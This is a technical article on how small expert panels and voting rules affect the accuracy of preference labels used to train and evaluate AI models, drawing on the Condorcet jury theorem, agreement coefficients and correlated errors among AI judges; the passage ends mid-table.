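# Label noise from small expert panels: how panel size and voting rules affect the reliability of preference data

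## How expert votes become preference labels

Preference data record which of two outputs from an AI model people judged to be better. Developers train language models and image generators on these data because automatic checks can't measure many qualities of an answer, such as tact or caution. They also use the data to test finished models. Crowdworkers can supply large numbers of judgements for everyday chat, but medicine, law and scientific research require specialists. Because specialists are scarce and expensive, projects in these fields often collect only three to ten votes on each comparison and store a single winner. That winner can be wrong, and it can also be unstable, meaning that a different panel of specialists would have picked the other output.

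An *item* is one prompt with two model outputs to compare, and its *panel* is the group of experts who vote on it. The *majority label* is the output that more than half of the panel preferred. The *vote margin* is the winner's votes minus the loser's, and a *split vote* has the smallest possible margin, such as 2–1 or 3–2. *Label noise* is the share of labels that differ from the preference they are meant to record.

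### One item from prompt to use

For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled 103,575 user prompts with paired answers from public collections and used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the 7,034 medical ones. The existing preference labels mostly reflected the taste of ordinary users, so the team asked three physicians to judge every item afresh.

Suppose a user asks whether a new blood-pressure tablet could be causing a dry cough. Output A confirms that it could and advises calling the prescriber. Output B explains the drug class in more detail but leaves out the advice. Two physicians vote for A and one for B, so the margin is one and the stored label is "A". GPT-5.1 then receives the question, both outputs and the preferred answer, and drafts 7 to 20 criteria for a good response. A physician suggests corrections, a second physician audits them, and the finished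 criteria are used to train a new model.

The drafting prompt has no field for the vote count, so from this point on a 2–1 item looks the same as a 3–0 item. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of items. On the remaining items, about 3,150, the label would have been reversed if one physician in the majority had voted differently.

Most projects turn votes into labels in a similar way. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known preference-based training method, into four steps. Annotators first compare outputs, and developers merge the judgements where several people judged the same outputs. The developers then train a reward model on the merged judgements and use it to fine-tune the language model. The individual votes are usually no longer visible after merging. Many projects also ask annotators to rate how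 much better the winner is on a graded scale, but almost everyone reduces the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*.

### What the labels are for

A *reward model* is a model trained on preference labels to score outputs. The link between scores and votes is usually a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a person prefers A as

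P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). In words: only the difference between the two scores counts, and the larger it is, the more surely people choose the higher-scoring output. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so as to make the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) small on average over all items.

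The formula predicts that outputs with similar scores will draw votes both ways, but the majority label discards this disagreement. If the model is fit to the 2–1 vote as three separate comparisons, the loss is lowest when A has a two-thirds chance of winning, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.69. If it is fit to the single label "A", the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, and only the other items and the limits of the model constrain that difference. A *soft label* would preserve the panel's split by storing 0.67 for this item.

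Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards outputs that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a known solution to the penalised problem: the best new model gives each output its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solve this for the reward, and it equals β times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses differences between rewards, so the prompt term cancels. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the original, what remains is

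P(A beats B) = σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]).

Training then raises this probability for the winner of each item, directly in the language model. Rafailov and colleagues point out that an item has more weight in the update when the model's current ranking contradicts the label more strongly. This is sensible if the label is right, but a wrong label pushes the model away from the true preference more strongly the better the model has learned that preference from other items.

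Preference labels can also be used to test a reward model without training one. A benchmark is a set of labelled items, and a reward model's score is the share of items on which it ranks the preferred output higher. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) tests models that handle images and text this way, with three expert judgements on each example without a known answer. AI judges, which are language models that compare outputs in place of people, are tested similarly. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), the AI judge matched the clinicians' majority label on overall preference 70.3% of the time, against 65.5% for a baseline that compares each clinician with the others. Label errors limit these scores, so a flawless judge would score 90% if one label in ten were wrong.

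Votes can also rank systems without first being turned into labels. In *XFlow* (2026), three radiation oncologists ranked three outlines of each lesion on chest X-rays, two of them drawn by AI models. *XFlow* then used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties to estimate each source's strength from the rankings.

### Rules for counting and discarding votes

Six rules, alone or in combination, cover most of current practice.

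- Simple majority: the output with more than half of the votes wins. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe this as standard for reward models.
- Unanimity: an item stays only if the whole panel agrees. *Omni-Reward* (2025), with its similar demand for consensus, lost 15% of its samples to disagreement.
- A higher threshold: the winner needs a set share of the votes, such as the 90% that Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, report for image pairs with 9 to 19 annotators each.
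- A third expert who settles ties: two experts vote, and another decides where they differ. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, list this among the usual ways to harmonise labels.
- Discussion followed by a second vote: in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after the annotators talked, and items still in dispute left the dataset.
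- One expert's label, checked by others: in Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), a test of whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals, each label comes from a single confident researcher.

Some of these rules can produce the same labels. When the first two experts disagree, a third who votes without knowing their votes produces the same label as a majority of three, and no third vote is needed when the first two agree. A 90% threshold requires unanimity on any panel of up to nine, because eight votes out of nine is 89%.

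Voting rules differ mainly in how they treat a split vote. Simple majority keeps the item, but the label doesn't show the split. Unanimity and high thresholds remove the item, so the dataset loses its close comparisons and keeps the easy ones. With discussion, the panel reconsiders the item. *SpeechCritic* (2026), on the quality of synthetic speech, takes a middle course by reporting 3–0 and 2–1 items separately and excluding only those without a strict majority.

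Other people can check every label or only a sample. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) starts from an automatic score and keeps a pair only if a human annotator confirms the ranking. For *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling dialogues, three licensed therapists voted on a random sample of 200 existing labels, and their majority vote matched 96% of them. This kind of check estimates the error rate of the whole set but doesn't correct labels outside the sample. *TASTE* compares its labels with the implied preferences of *held-out raters*, experts whose votes did not help to make the label, and the two agreed 77% of the time.

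Combining voting rules can make a close vote look like a firm one. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five votes per item on a scale from −3 (the first output is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three votes closest to one another, dropped the item if these were more than two points apart, and rounded the average. If the votes are −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the panel has split 3–2, but the filter keeps only 2, 2 and 3. The stored label is then 2 ("better"), which doesn't show that two annotators preferred the first output. Items whose average rounded to zero counted as ties, which the team published but left out of reward-model training.

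### Why experts disagree

Sometimes a voter makes a mistake. The researchers in *TASTE* discussed their disagreements in pairs before revising their ratings. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 of these disagreements by main cause, and in 17% of them the main cause was that one researcher had misread the proposal.

In other cases the two outputs are nearly equal, and the vote could go either way on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had first called the winner "slightly" better, and in 34 of the 46 (74%) where they had called it "much" better. The participants were ordinary users, and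 with so few comparisons the gap between the two groups could be chance. Still, different standards between people cannot explain why someone disagrees with their own earlier vote. Near-equality doesn't fully explain it either, since about a quarter of the strong preferences also flipped.

Experts may also hold different standards. Two researchers in *TASTE* disagreed about a proposal to check whether attacks that bypass a model's safety training leave detatectable traces. One considered it the simplest and most basic first step, while the other thought it wasn't novel enough and preferred a different proposal. Both kept their rankings after discussing it. Differences in how researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty account for 21% of the disagreements in the study. Another 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. These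 differences in expectation don't fit neatly under any of the three headings, because there may be a right answer but nobody can check it when voting.

Taste matters more in general chat data. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements. One of their examples is the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, with one answer of 356 words and another of 53.

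When an expert has a preference but the vote fails to record it because of a slip, the error is noise, and a second reading or more votes would help. The term fits only partly when two outputs are nearly equal. If one is slightly better, the experts' votes will vary and the panel can choose the worse one. But neither label is wrong if there is no real difference, and the mistake is recording a winner at all.

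Researchers disagree about whether to call it "noise" when experts vote differently because their standards differ. Kraus and Kroll reserve the word for variation that obscures a true label, and want to preserve disagreement that stems from people's beliefs and experience. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related argument that where several judgements are valid, aggregation determines which of them the model can still learn from. For Coyne, the answer depends on the purpose of the votes. If annotators stand in for the system's designers or report on a matter of fact, a yes-or-no label is defensible and disagreement counts as error, but if they represent a community's standards, the spread of votes is what should be measured.

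Most developers convene expert panels for their knowledge of facts, which favours the first reading. But a physician's vote on the cough question mixes a fact (can this tablet cause a cough?) with a judgement about how much advice a patient should get, and only the fact has an answer that all physicians ought to share. Treating every vote as equally valid doesn't solve the problem either because, as Kraus and Kroll point out, people also misread and lose concentration in subjective tasks. A stored count of 2–1 doesn't show whether the split came from a mistake or a difference in judgement.

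### Good averages and correct labels

How much a wrong label matters depends on how the label is used. Suppose labels are used to compare two models, one of which truly wins 60% of the comparisons. If one label in ten is flipped at random, that model will appear to win 58% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Its lead shrinks but it still ranks first, and labeling more items makes the estimate more precise, as far as the budget allows. This assumes that errors are unrelated to which model produced the output. If the panelists all overrate long answers, their labels will favor the wordier model, and labeling more items won't remove that bias.

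*Whose Gold?* (2026) shows that two groups of annotators can disagree on many individual labels and still agree on average. In the MultiPref dataset it uses, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair of outputs. The majority labels of the two groups differed on 23.6% of the 2,885 items compared, and on 9.2% the groups chose opposite winners. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order. This is only partly reassuring, because few models in a set of six are close enough to swap places. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with a probability of 0.86.

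Training a reward model falls in between. Thousands of items shape the same scores, so random errors partly cancel, but if only a handful of items concern a rare drug interaction, each of their labels matters more. In Lyu and colleagues' procedure, errors don't cancel at the drafting stage because each set of criteria comes from a single label. If that label is wrong, the draft explains why the worse answer is better, and the error remains unless the reviewing physicians catch it. Small benchmarks are also sensitive to wrong labels. *TASTE* has 92 items, so each wrong label can move a model's score by about one percentage point, and anyone who studies a model's failures one by one needs to know that each label is right.

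A panel that casts 3,000 votes can label 1,000 items with three votes each or 3,000 items with one vote each. Labeling more items is often better for comparing two models on average, but criteria drafted item by item need the extra votes on each label.

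## What probability theory says about small majorities

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a jury that decides by majority reaches the right verdict. His result, the Condorcet jury theorem, holds for any group that votes between two options, including a panel of experts comparing two outputs. The calculation uses one number about the voters, *rater accuracy* (q), which is the chance that one expert's vote matches the preference the label is meant to record. An expert with q = 0.7 picks the right output seven times out of ten.

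Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, list Condorcet's five assumptions. The experts vote independently, each has the same probability q of being right, and a simple majority decides. Exactly one of the two outputs is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct before the vote. Under these assumptions, as a panel grows, its accuracy rises toward 100% if q is above one half, falls toward zero if q is below one half, and stays the same if q is exactly one half.

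Real panels violate most of these assumptions, some of them badly. The simple case is still a useful baseline for measuring how much each violation reduces reliability.

### The accuracy of a majority

A panel with an odd number n of experts is right when more than half of its members are. The chance that exactly h of them are right is C(n, h) q^h (1 − q)^(n − h), where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h experts out of n. The accuracy of the majority label is the sum over all the cases in which h is more than half of n:

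P(majority right) = Σ C(n, h) q^h (1 − q)^(n − h), for h > n/2.

With three experts and q = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784.

| Panel size | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.784 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.837 | 0.942 |
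| 7 | 0.710 | 0.874 | 0.967 |
| 9 | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.980 |

Three experts with q = 0.8 do about as well as nine with q = 0.7, and nine with q = 0.6 are only slightly better than a single expert with q = 0.7. A project may gain more from finding more accurate experts, or making its instructions clearer, than from tripling the panel.

The gains shrink because extra votes matter only when the vote is close. Two experts who join a panel of three can change the label only if the first vote was 2–1 and both side with the minority. At q = 0.7, this corrects a wrong label on 9.3% of items and makes a correct one wrong on 4.0%, for a net gain of 5.3 percentage points. Going from seven experts to nine gains 2.7 points. When q is below one half, the added experts make more labels wrong than they correct. With q = 0.4, accuracy falls from 0.40 for one expert to 0.35 for three and 0.27 for nine.

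Specialists are unlikely to be wrong about most items in their own field, but q can easily fall below one half on a particular kind of item. Suppose an answer relies on an invented citation that looks genuine, and only a few experts look it up. Adding experts to the panel then makes the wrong label more likely.

Adding a fourth expert to a panel of three does not improve accuracy if the panel breaks ties with a coin flip. The fourth vote can change the result only when the first three split 2–1 and the fourth sides with the minority. The coin then picks the better output half the time. The original majority was also right in half of these cases, because a 2–2 vote is balanced evidence, so four experts with q = 0.7 are right on 78.4% of items, the same as three. The fourth vote does help if the project drops tied items instead. This removes 26% of items, and the remaining labels are 89% accurate.

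### What a 2–1 vote is worth

The table averages over all the votes a panel might cast. For a single item, we also know the vote count, which considerably changes the estimated reliability of the label.

Suppose h experts vote for output A and k vote for output B. If A is better, then h experts were right and k were wrong, which happens with probability C(n, h) q^h (1 − q)^k. If B is better, the same votes have probability C(n, h) q^k (1 − q)^h. Dividing one by the other cancels the counting term, and since A and B started out equally likely, what remains is the odds in favour of A:

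odds that the majority is right = (q / (1 − q))^(h − k).

The odds that the label is right depend on the vote margin, not the panel's size. Each vote for B cancels one vote for A, so a 2–1 vote and a 3–2 vote both give exactly as much evidence as one expert's vote. If each expert is right with probability q = 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3, and the label is right 70% of the time. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, notes that Condorcet came to describe majorities by their margin rather than as fractions such as two-thirds.

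Larger panels are still more accurate on average, because they sometimes produce larger margins. With q = 0.7 the votes fall out as follows.

| Panel size | Vote | Margin | Share of items | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 | 3 | 37% | 93% |
| 3 | 2–1 | 1 | 63% | 70% |
| 5 | 5–0 | 5 | 17% | 99% |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3 | 39% | 93% |
| 5 | 3–2 | 1 | 44% | 70% |

A five-expert panel mislabels 16% of items, and about four-fifths of those errors come from 3–2 votes. A project with money for a second round of checking would find most of its wrong labels among the items decided 3–2.

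The same formula gives the margin needed for a chosen level of confidence. At q = 0.7, 95% confidence in a label requires a margin of at least four votes, such as 4–0 or 5–1, which a panel of three cannot produce. At q = 0.8, a margin of three is enough.

### Unanimity and other thresholds

Under a unanimity rule, three experts with q = 0.7 keep 370 items out of 1,000, and 343 of those labels are right (93%). Five experts keep about 170, of which two or three are wrong (99% accuracy). The rule also throws away many good labels, since the majority had picked the better output on 441 of the 630 items that three experts drop.

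If all items are equally hard, the voting rule drops items at random, and those that remain are a representative sample of the whole set. When difficulty varies, the rule is more likely to drop hard items, so a benchmark built from the rest will overstate the performance of any model that does well on easy comparisons.

Thresholds that require a fixed share of the votes can also treat equally reliable results differently. Unanimity, for example, keeps a 3–0 vote and discards a 4–1 vote, although the two are equally reliable in Condorcet's model. List shows that a fixed share also becomes stricter as the panel grows. Under the 90% threshold from *HPSv3*, nine annotators have to be unanimous and nineteen need at least 18–1. If q were 0.7, about 4% of items would pass with nine annotators and 1% with nineteen, so paying for more votes would shrink the dataset. With very large panels, almost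 every item would pass if q were above 0.9, and almost none would if it were below. List therefore recommends that groups wanting a stricter rule than simple majority require a fixed margin instead. This advice depends on Condorcet's assumptions, and the case for it is considerably weaker when items differ in difficulty.

### Uneven starting odds and uneven experts

The margin formula assumes that both outputs are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. List's more general version multiplies the odds from that formula by the starting odds. Suppose one output comes from a new model that was better in 80% of earlier comparisons with the old one. If the panel votes 2–1 for the old model's output, the odds that this output is better are 1/4 × 7/3, or about 0.58, which is a 37% chance. The majority label is therefore probably wrong, even though every expert is competent and independent.

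Experts may also recognise one kind of winner more easily than another, as List discusses for jurors who are better at detecting innocence than guilt. In preference data, the obvious concern is length. Suppose experts are right 80% of the time when the longer output is better but only 60% of the time when the shorter one is. Each vote for the longer output then doubles the odds that it is better (0.8/0.4), while each vote for the shorter output triples the odds that it is better (0.6/0.2). A 2–1 vote for the shorter output is right 82% of the time, but a 2–1 vote for the longer one is right only 57% of the time. A 3–2 vote for the longer output is right just 47% of the time, so it is more likely to be wrong than right. Reliability therefore depends on the number of dissenting votes as well as the margin.

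Experts also differ in q. Owen and colleagues give the extreme example of a panel with one perfect voter and two voters whose accuracy is 0.28. The panel's average accuracy is 0.52, but its majority vote has an accuracy of 0.48. In a milder case, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority reaches 0.79, which is slightly better than three experts at 0.7 but clearly worse than the best expert alone.

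If the panel knew how accurate each expert was, it could weight their votes. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. The strong expert's vote gives odds of 9 to 1, and the other two votes give odds of 1.5 to 1 each, or 2.25 to 1 together, so the strong expert should win even when both colleagues disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reports that a weighted majority of this kind is the best rule for independent voters in general. Simple majority is reasonable when nobody knows who is more accurate, and finding out takes many votes from each expert.

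### Items of different difficulty

Suppose that half the items are easy, with q = 0.9, and half are so hard that experts do no better than chance, with q = 0.5. One expert is still right on 70% of items on average, but a majority vote of three experts is right on only 73.6%, five on 74.6% and nine on 75.0%. The gain is small because a single expert already gets 90% of the easy items right, and extra votes don't improve accuracy on the hard ones.

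No panel can exceed 75% accuracy on this mixture. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the jury theorem in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the upper limit on accuracy is the share of cases on which voters tend to be right, plus half the share on which they are at chance. Cases on which they tend to be wrong add nothing. If each expert is right with probability q = 0.8 on four-fifths of the items and q = 0.3 on the rest, perhaps those with invented citations, the limit is 80%. A panel of five reaches 79% overall, but it is wrong on 84% of the misleading items, compared with 70% for a single expert.

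Mixed difficulty also makes a one-vote margin less reliable. In the half-easy, half-hard dataset, a 2–1 vote is right 61% of the time and a 3–2 vote 55%, compared with 70% for one expert's vote. Most 3–2 votes come from the hard items, so a vote that close suggests that the experts could not tell the outputs apart.

In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson (2009) build this idea into the theorem by first treating every value of juror competence q between one half and one as equally likely, then using the vote as evidence about q as well as about the right answer. Their formula gives the majority a 75% chance of being right after a 1–0 vote, 69% after 2–1 and 66% after 3–2. It also gives 94% for 3–0 and 89% for 4–1, two votes to which Condorcet's formula gives the same probability. A 10–0 verdict is 99.95% likely to be right and a 56–44 verdict 88%,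 even though the 56–44 vote has the larger margin (12 votes against 10).

This partly restores the case for share-based thresholds. If q is fixed and known, only the margin matters. If items vary in difficulty and nobody knows which are hard, as in most preference data, a project should record both the margin and the panel size. A split vote from five experts is, if anything, weaker evidence than a single vote from a randomly chosen expert.

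Unanimous labels are also less accurate on the mixed dataset. Three experts agree on 49% of items, and their labels for those items are 87% accurate instead of 93%. A quarter of the items they agree on are hard. Five experts agree on a third of items, a tenth of which are hard, and their labels are 95% accurate. Requiring unanimity removes most of the hard items, but experts agree on the remaining hard ones only by chance, so those labels are no better than a coin toss.

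### Errors that experts share

Experts who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that secret voting stops one vote from influencing another but doesn't make the votes statistically independent. The voters may have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked under the same distracting conditions. Three cardiologists trained on the same outdated guideline, for example, will tend to make the same errors.

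The usual way to express the loss is the *effective number of votes*, which is how many independent votes a panel with shared errors is worth. Let ρ be the average correlation between two experts' errors across items, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together. The average of n independent votes has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one vote. With correlated errors, the variance is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to the variance of a smaller, independent panel gives

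effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Panel size | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that, for numerical estimates, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

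*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect for AI judges. Nine language models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were already worth 1.96, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

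The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, and their majority was right on about 94%. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between the real and simulated panels in the main analysis and 14% in a finer one. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous labels were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the rest, but with independent errors nearly all unanimous labels would have been right.

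The same thing happened with preference pairs. On 1,000 items from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better output is known, the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best judge was right 95.5% of the time. Drawing the judges from different companies didn't help much. On the sentence task, the correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried methods that give more weight to accurate judges, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap.

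Voting can still help despite these results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels shopping data, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every member. Kohli could identify the best judge only because the correct answers were known, and they rarely are when a panel is needed. The bigger danger is overconfidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, so treating all ten votes as independent would understate the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85.

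People may share fewer errors than language models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This implies a ρ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, which would make a panel of five worth three to four votes. But the comparison favours the humans, because the majority of the same 100 people defined the correct answer, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct. They were also general annotators. Five specialists with the same training could easily share more errors, and Kohli's figures can't show whether they do.

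The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, so putting it into the binomial formula doesn't reliably give a panel's accuracy. In the half-easy, half-hard dataset, experts vote independently on each item, but their errors have a correlation of 0.19 because they fail on the same hard items. The majority vote of five experts is right on 74.6% of items. If all items were equally hard and the panel copied one persuasive member on 19% of them, voting independently on the rest, the correlation would again be 0.19 and each expert would still have q = 0.7, but the majority vote would be right on 81%. A project that knows ρ can tell that its panel is less reliable than the same number of independent experts, but not exactly how many labels are wrong.

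### Whether there is a correct answer

All these calculations assume that one output really is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the controversial philosophical premise of jury theorems. Critics doubt that moral or political decisions have correct answers, and judgements of taste may have none. If there is no fact about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, a vote has nothing to match, so q has no meaning for that item. The objection also partly applies to the question about the blood-pressure tablet and the dry cough, which mixes fact with judgement.

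One reply is to define the correct label as the one most members of a larger expert population would choose. The encyclopedia discusses theorems of this type, in which a collective decision is correct if it is correct for most individuals. Owen and colleagues also suggest reading q as the chance that a voter selects a given option, without assuming anything about competence. The theorem then describes how a group's majority choice relates to its members' average preferences.

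Suppose 70% of all physicians who treat high blood pressure would prefer output A. Then A is the correct label by definition, and a physician drawn at random has q = 0.7. A panel of three matches the profession's majority 78.4% of the time and a panel of five 83.7%, as in the first table. Two of the troublesome assumptions now hold. The majority side is always more than half the population, so q can't fall below 0.5, and random draws from a large population are independent. Difficulty still varies, because the profession is more divided on some items than others. If it splits 55 to 45, a panel of five picks the majority side 59% of the time and a panel of nine 62%.

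Treating a panel's vote as an estimate of the majority view among physicians only works if the panel resembles a random sample, and three colleagues from one hospital do not. It also means that a label is wrong only when it differs from the majority view. If most physicians wrongly believe that the tablet can't cause a cough, a label that repeats their mistake counts as correct, and a larger panel will reproduce it more reliably. A developer who wants medically accurate answers would have to check that belief against clinical evidence. The majority view is a sensible target for how much advice to give, but it ignores how strongly physicians feel. When they split 55 to 45, either label also leaves out at least 45% of them, and a soft label of 0.55 would describe their views better.

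## Estimating error from the votes alone

Condorcet's formula gives the accuracy of a majority vote from the accuracy of the individual experts, which few projects know. They have each expert's vote on each item, but no answer key. They can easily count how often the experts agree, but estimating how often the experts are right requires assumptions, some of which can't be tested with the votes.

### Agreement and chance

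*Pairwise agreement* (a) is the chance that two experts vote the same way on an item. A panel of three contains three pairs of experts. All three pairs agree in a 3–0 vote, but only one does in a 2–1 vote. The physicians in *ClinAlign* were unanimous on 55.2% of items, so their pairwise agreement was about 70% (0.552 + 0.448/3), assuming that every physician chose one of the two answers. Because the same votes produce both percentages, comparing one project's unanimity with another's pairwise agreement can easily make the less consistent panel look more consistent.

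Two people who toss coins also agree half the time. An *agreement coefficient* corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the experts achieved:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance. The common coefficients differ in how they calculate chance agreement and in the types of data they can be used on.

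- Cohen's kappa is for two fixed experts who both vote on every item. Chance agreement depends on each expert's own habits. If one picks the first output 60% of the time and the other 70%, they would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of items.
- Fleiss' kappa is for panels with the same number of votes on every item, and the members may change from item to item. It pools all the votes, so if p is the share that went to the first output, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)².
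- Krippendorff's alpha also accepts missing votes and graded scales. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. On a graded scale, "much better" against "slightly better" counts as a smaller disagreement than "much better" against "much worse". For complete two-way votes, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) warns against using Cohen's kappa for panels whose members rotate, because its chance correction assumes that the same two people label every item. Many papers report no chance-corrected statistic at all, including 26 of the 55 in Caban's hand-picked sample of papers on evaluating AI agents.

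### Skewed labels

Kappa falls when one label is much more common than the others, even if raw agreement stays high. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), four language models judged whether the legal passages supplied with each question supported the answer, for 1,139 AI answers about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time on average, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.379.

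Kappa is much lower than raw agreement here because 86% of the answers were labelled "fully supported". Two judges who each gave that label to a random 86% of answers would both give it to 74% of them (0.86²), and the three rarer labels bring chance agreement up to 74.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.843 − 0.747) / (1 − 0.747) = 0.379. With two equally common labels, the same raw agreement would have given 0.69. The correction matters little when labels are balanced and agreement is very high, as in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), where two annotators agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985.

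The low kappa in the legal data reflects a real weakness, though. If every disagreement was between "fully supported" and one of the other labels, a second judge found a fault in only about 44% of the answers that the first judge had faulted. That is well above the 14% expected by chance, but still a poor basis for deciding which answers are faulty. The final preference labels were more stable. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt them from the other judges' annotations, 91.7% kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. Most preferences depended on whether the model had tried to answer at all, and the judges almost never disagreed about that. No lawyers took part, so these figures measure consistency between language models, not legal accuracy.

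In extreme cases, the coefficient can turn negative where raters agree most. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters tracked how far each of several chatbots had recognised a user's delusions. Alpha was 0.84 for one chatbot and slightly negative for four others, even though the raters agreed more about those four than about any others. A chance-corrected coefficient requires real variation between the items rated, and there was almost none here because those four chatbots never left the lowest stage of the scale.

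Preference datasets usually avoid the problem by showing the two outputs in random order, so that each position wins about half the time. Coding the same votes by model brings the skew back. Suppose two experts agree on 80% of items and each prefers the new model's output 80% of the time. Coding their votes as "first output" or "second output" gives a chance agreement of 50% and a kappa of 0.60. Coding them as "new model" or "old model" raises chance agreement to 68% and lowers kappa to 0.38, because the baseline changes from coin tosses to random votes that favor the new model 80% of the time.

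### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often call a kappa above 0.41 "moderate" and one above 0.61 "substantial", following a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. *Measuring agreement among several raters* points out that these bands rest on Landis and Koch's personal experience with Cohen's kappa in two-by-two tables, without supporting evidence, and ignore how many raters, items and categories a study had. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* adds that the bands ignore statistical uncertainty, and that the same votes can be "moderate" by one coefficient and "substantial" by another.

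Krippendorff's own cut-offs are stricter, at 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for firm ones. Caban proposes a middle tier of 0.70 for safety and fairness scoring and keeps 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. These cut-offs are all conventions, and none translates directly into a share of wrong labels, the figure a project needs.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two experts each have rater accuracy q and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

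a = q² + (1 − q)².

This rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2q − 1)², which gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If the experts agree on 63% of items, 2a − 1 is 0.26, its square root is 0.51, and q is about 0.755. If they agree on 73%, q is about 0.84. When the labels are balanced, 2a − 1 also equals kappa.

| Pairwise agreement | Kappa, balanced labels | Implied q | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.66 | 73% |
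| 63% | 0.26 | 0.755 | 85% |
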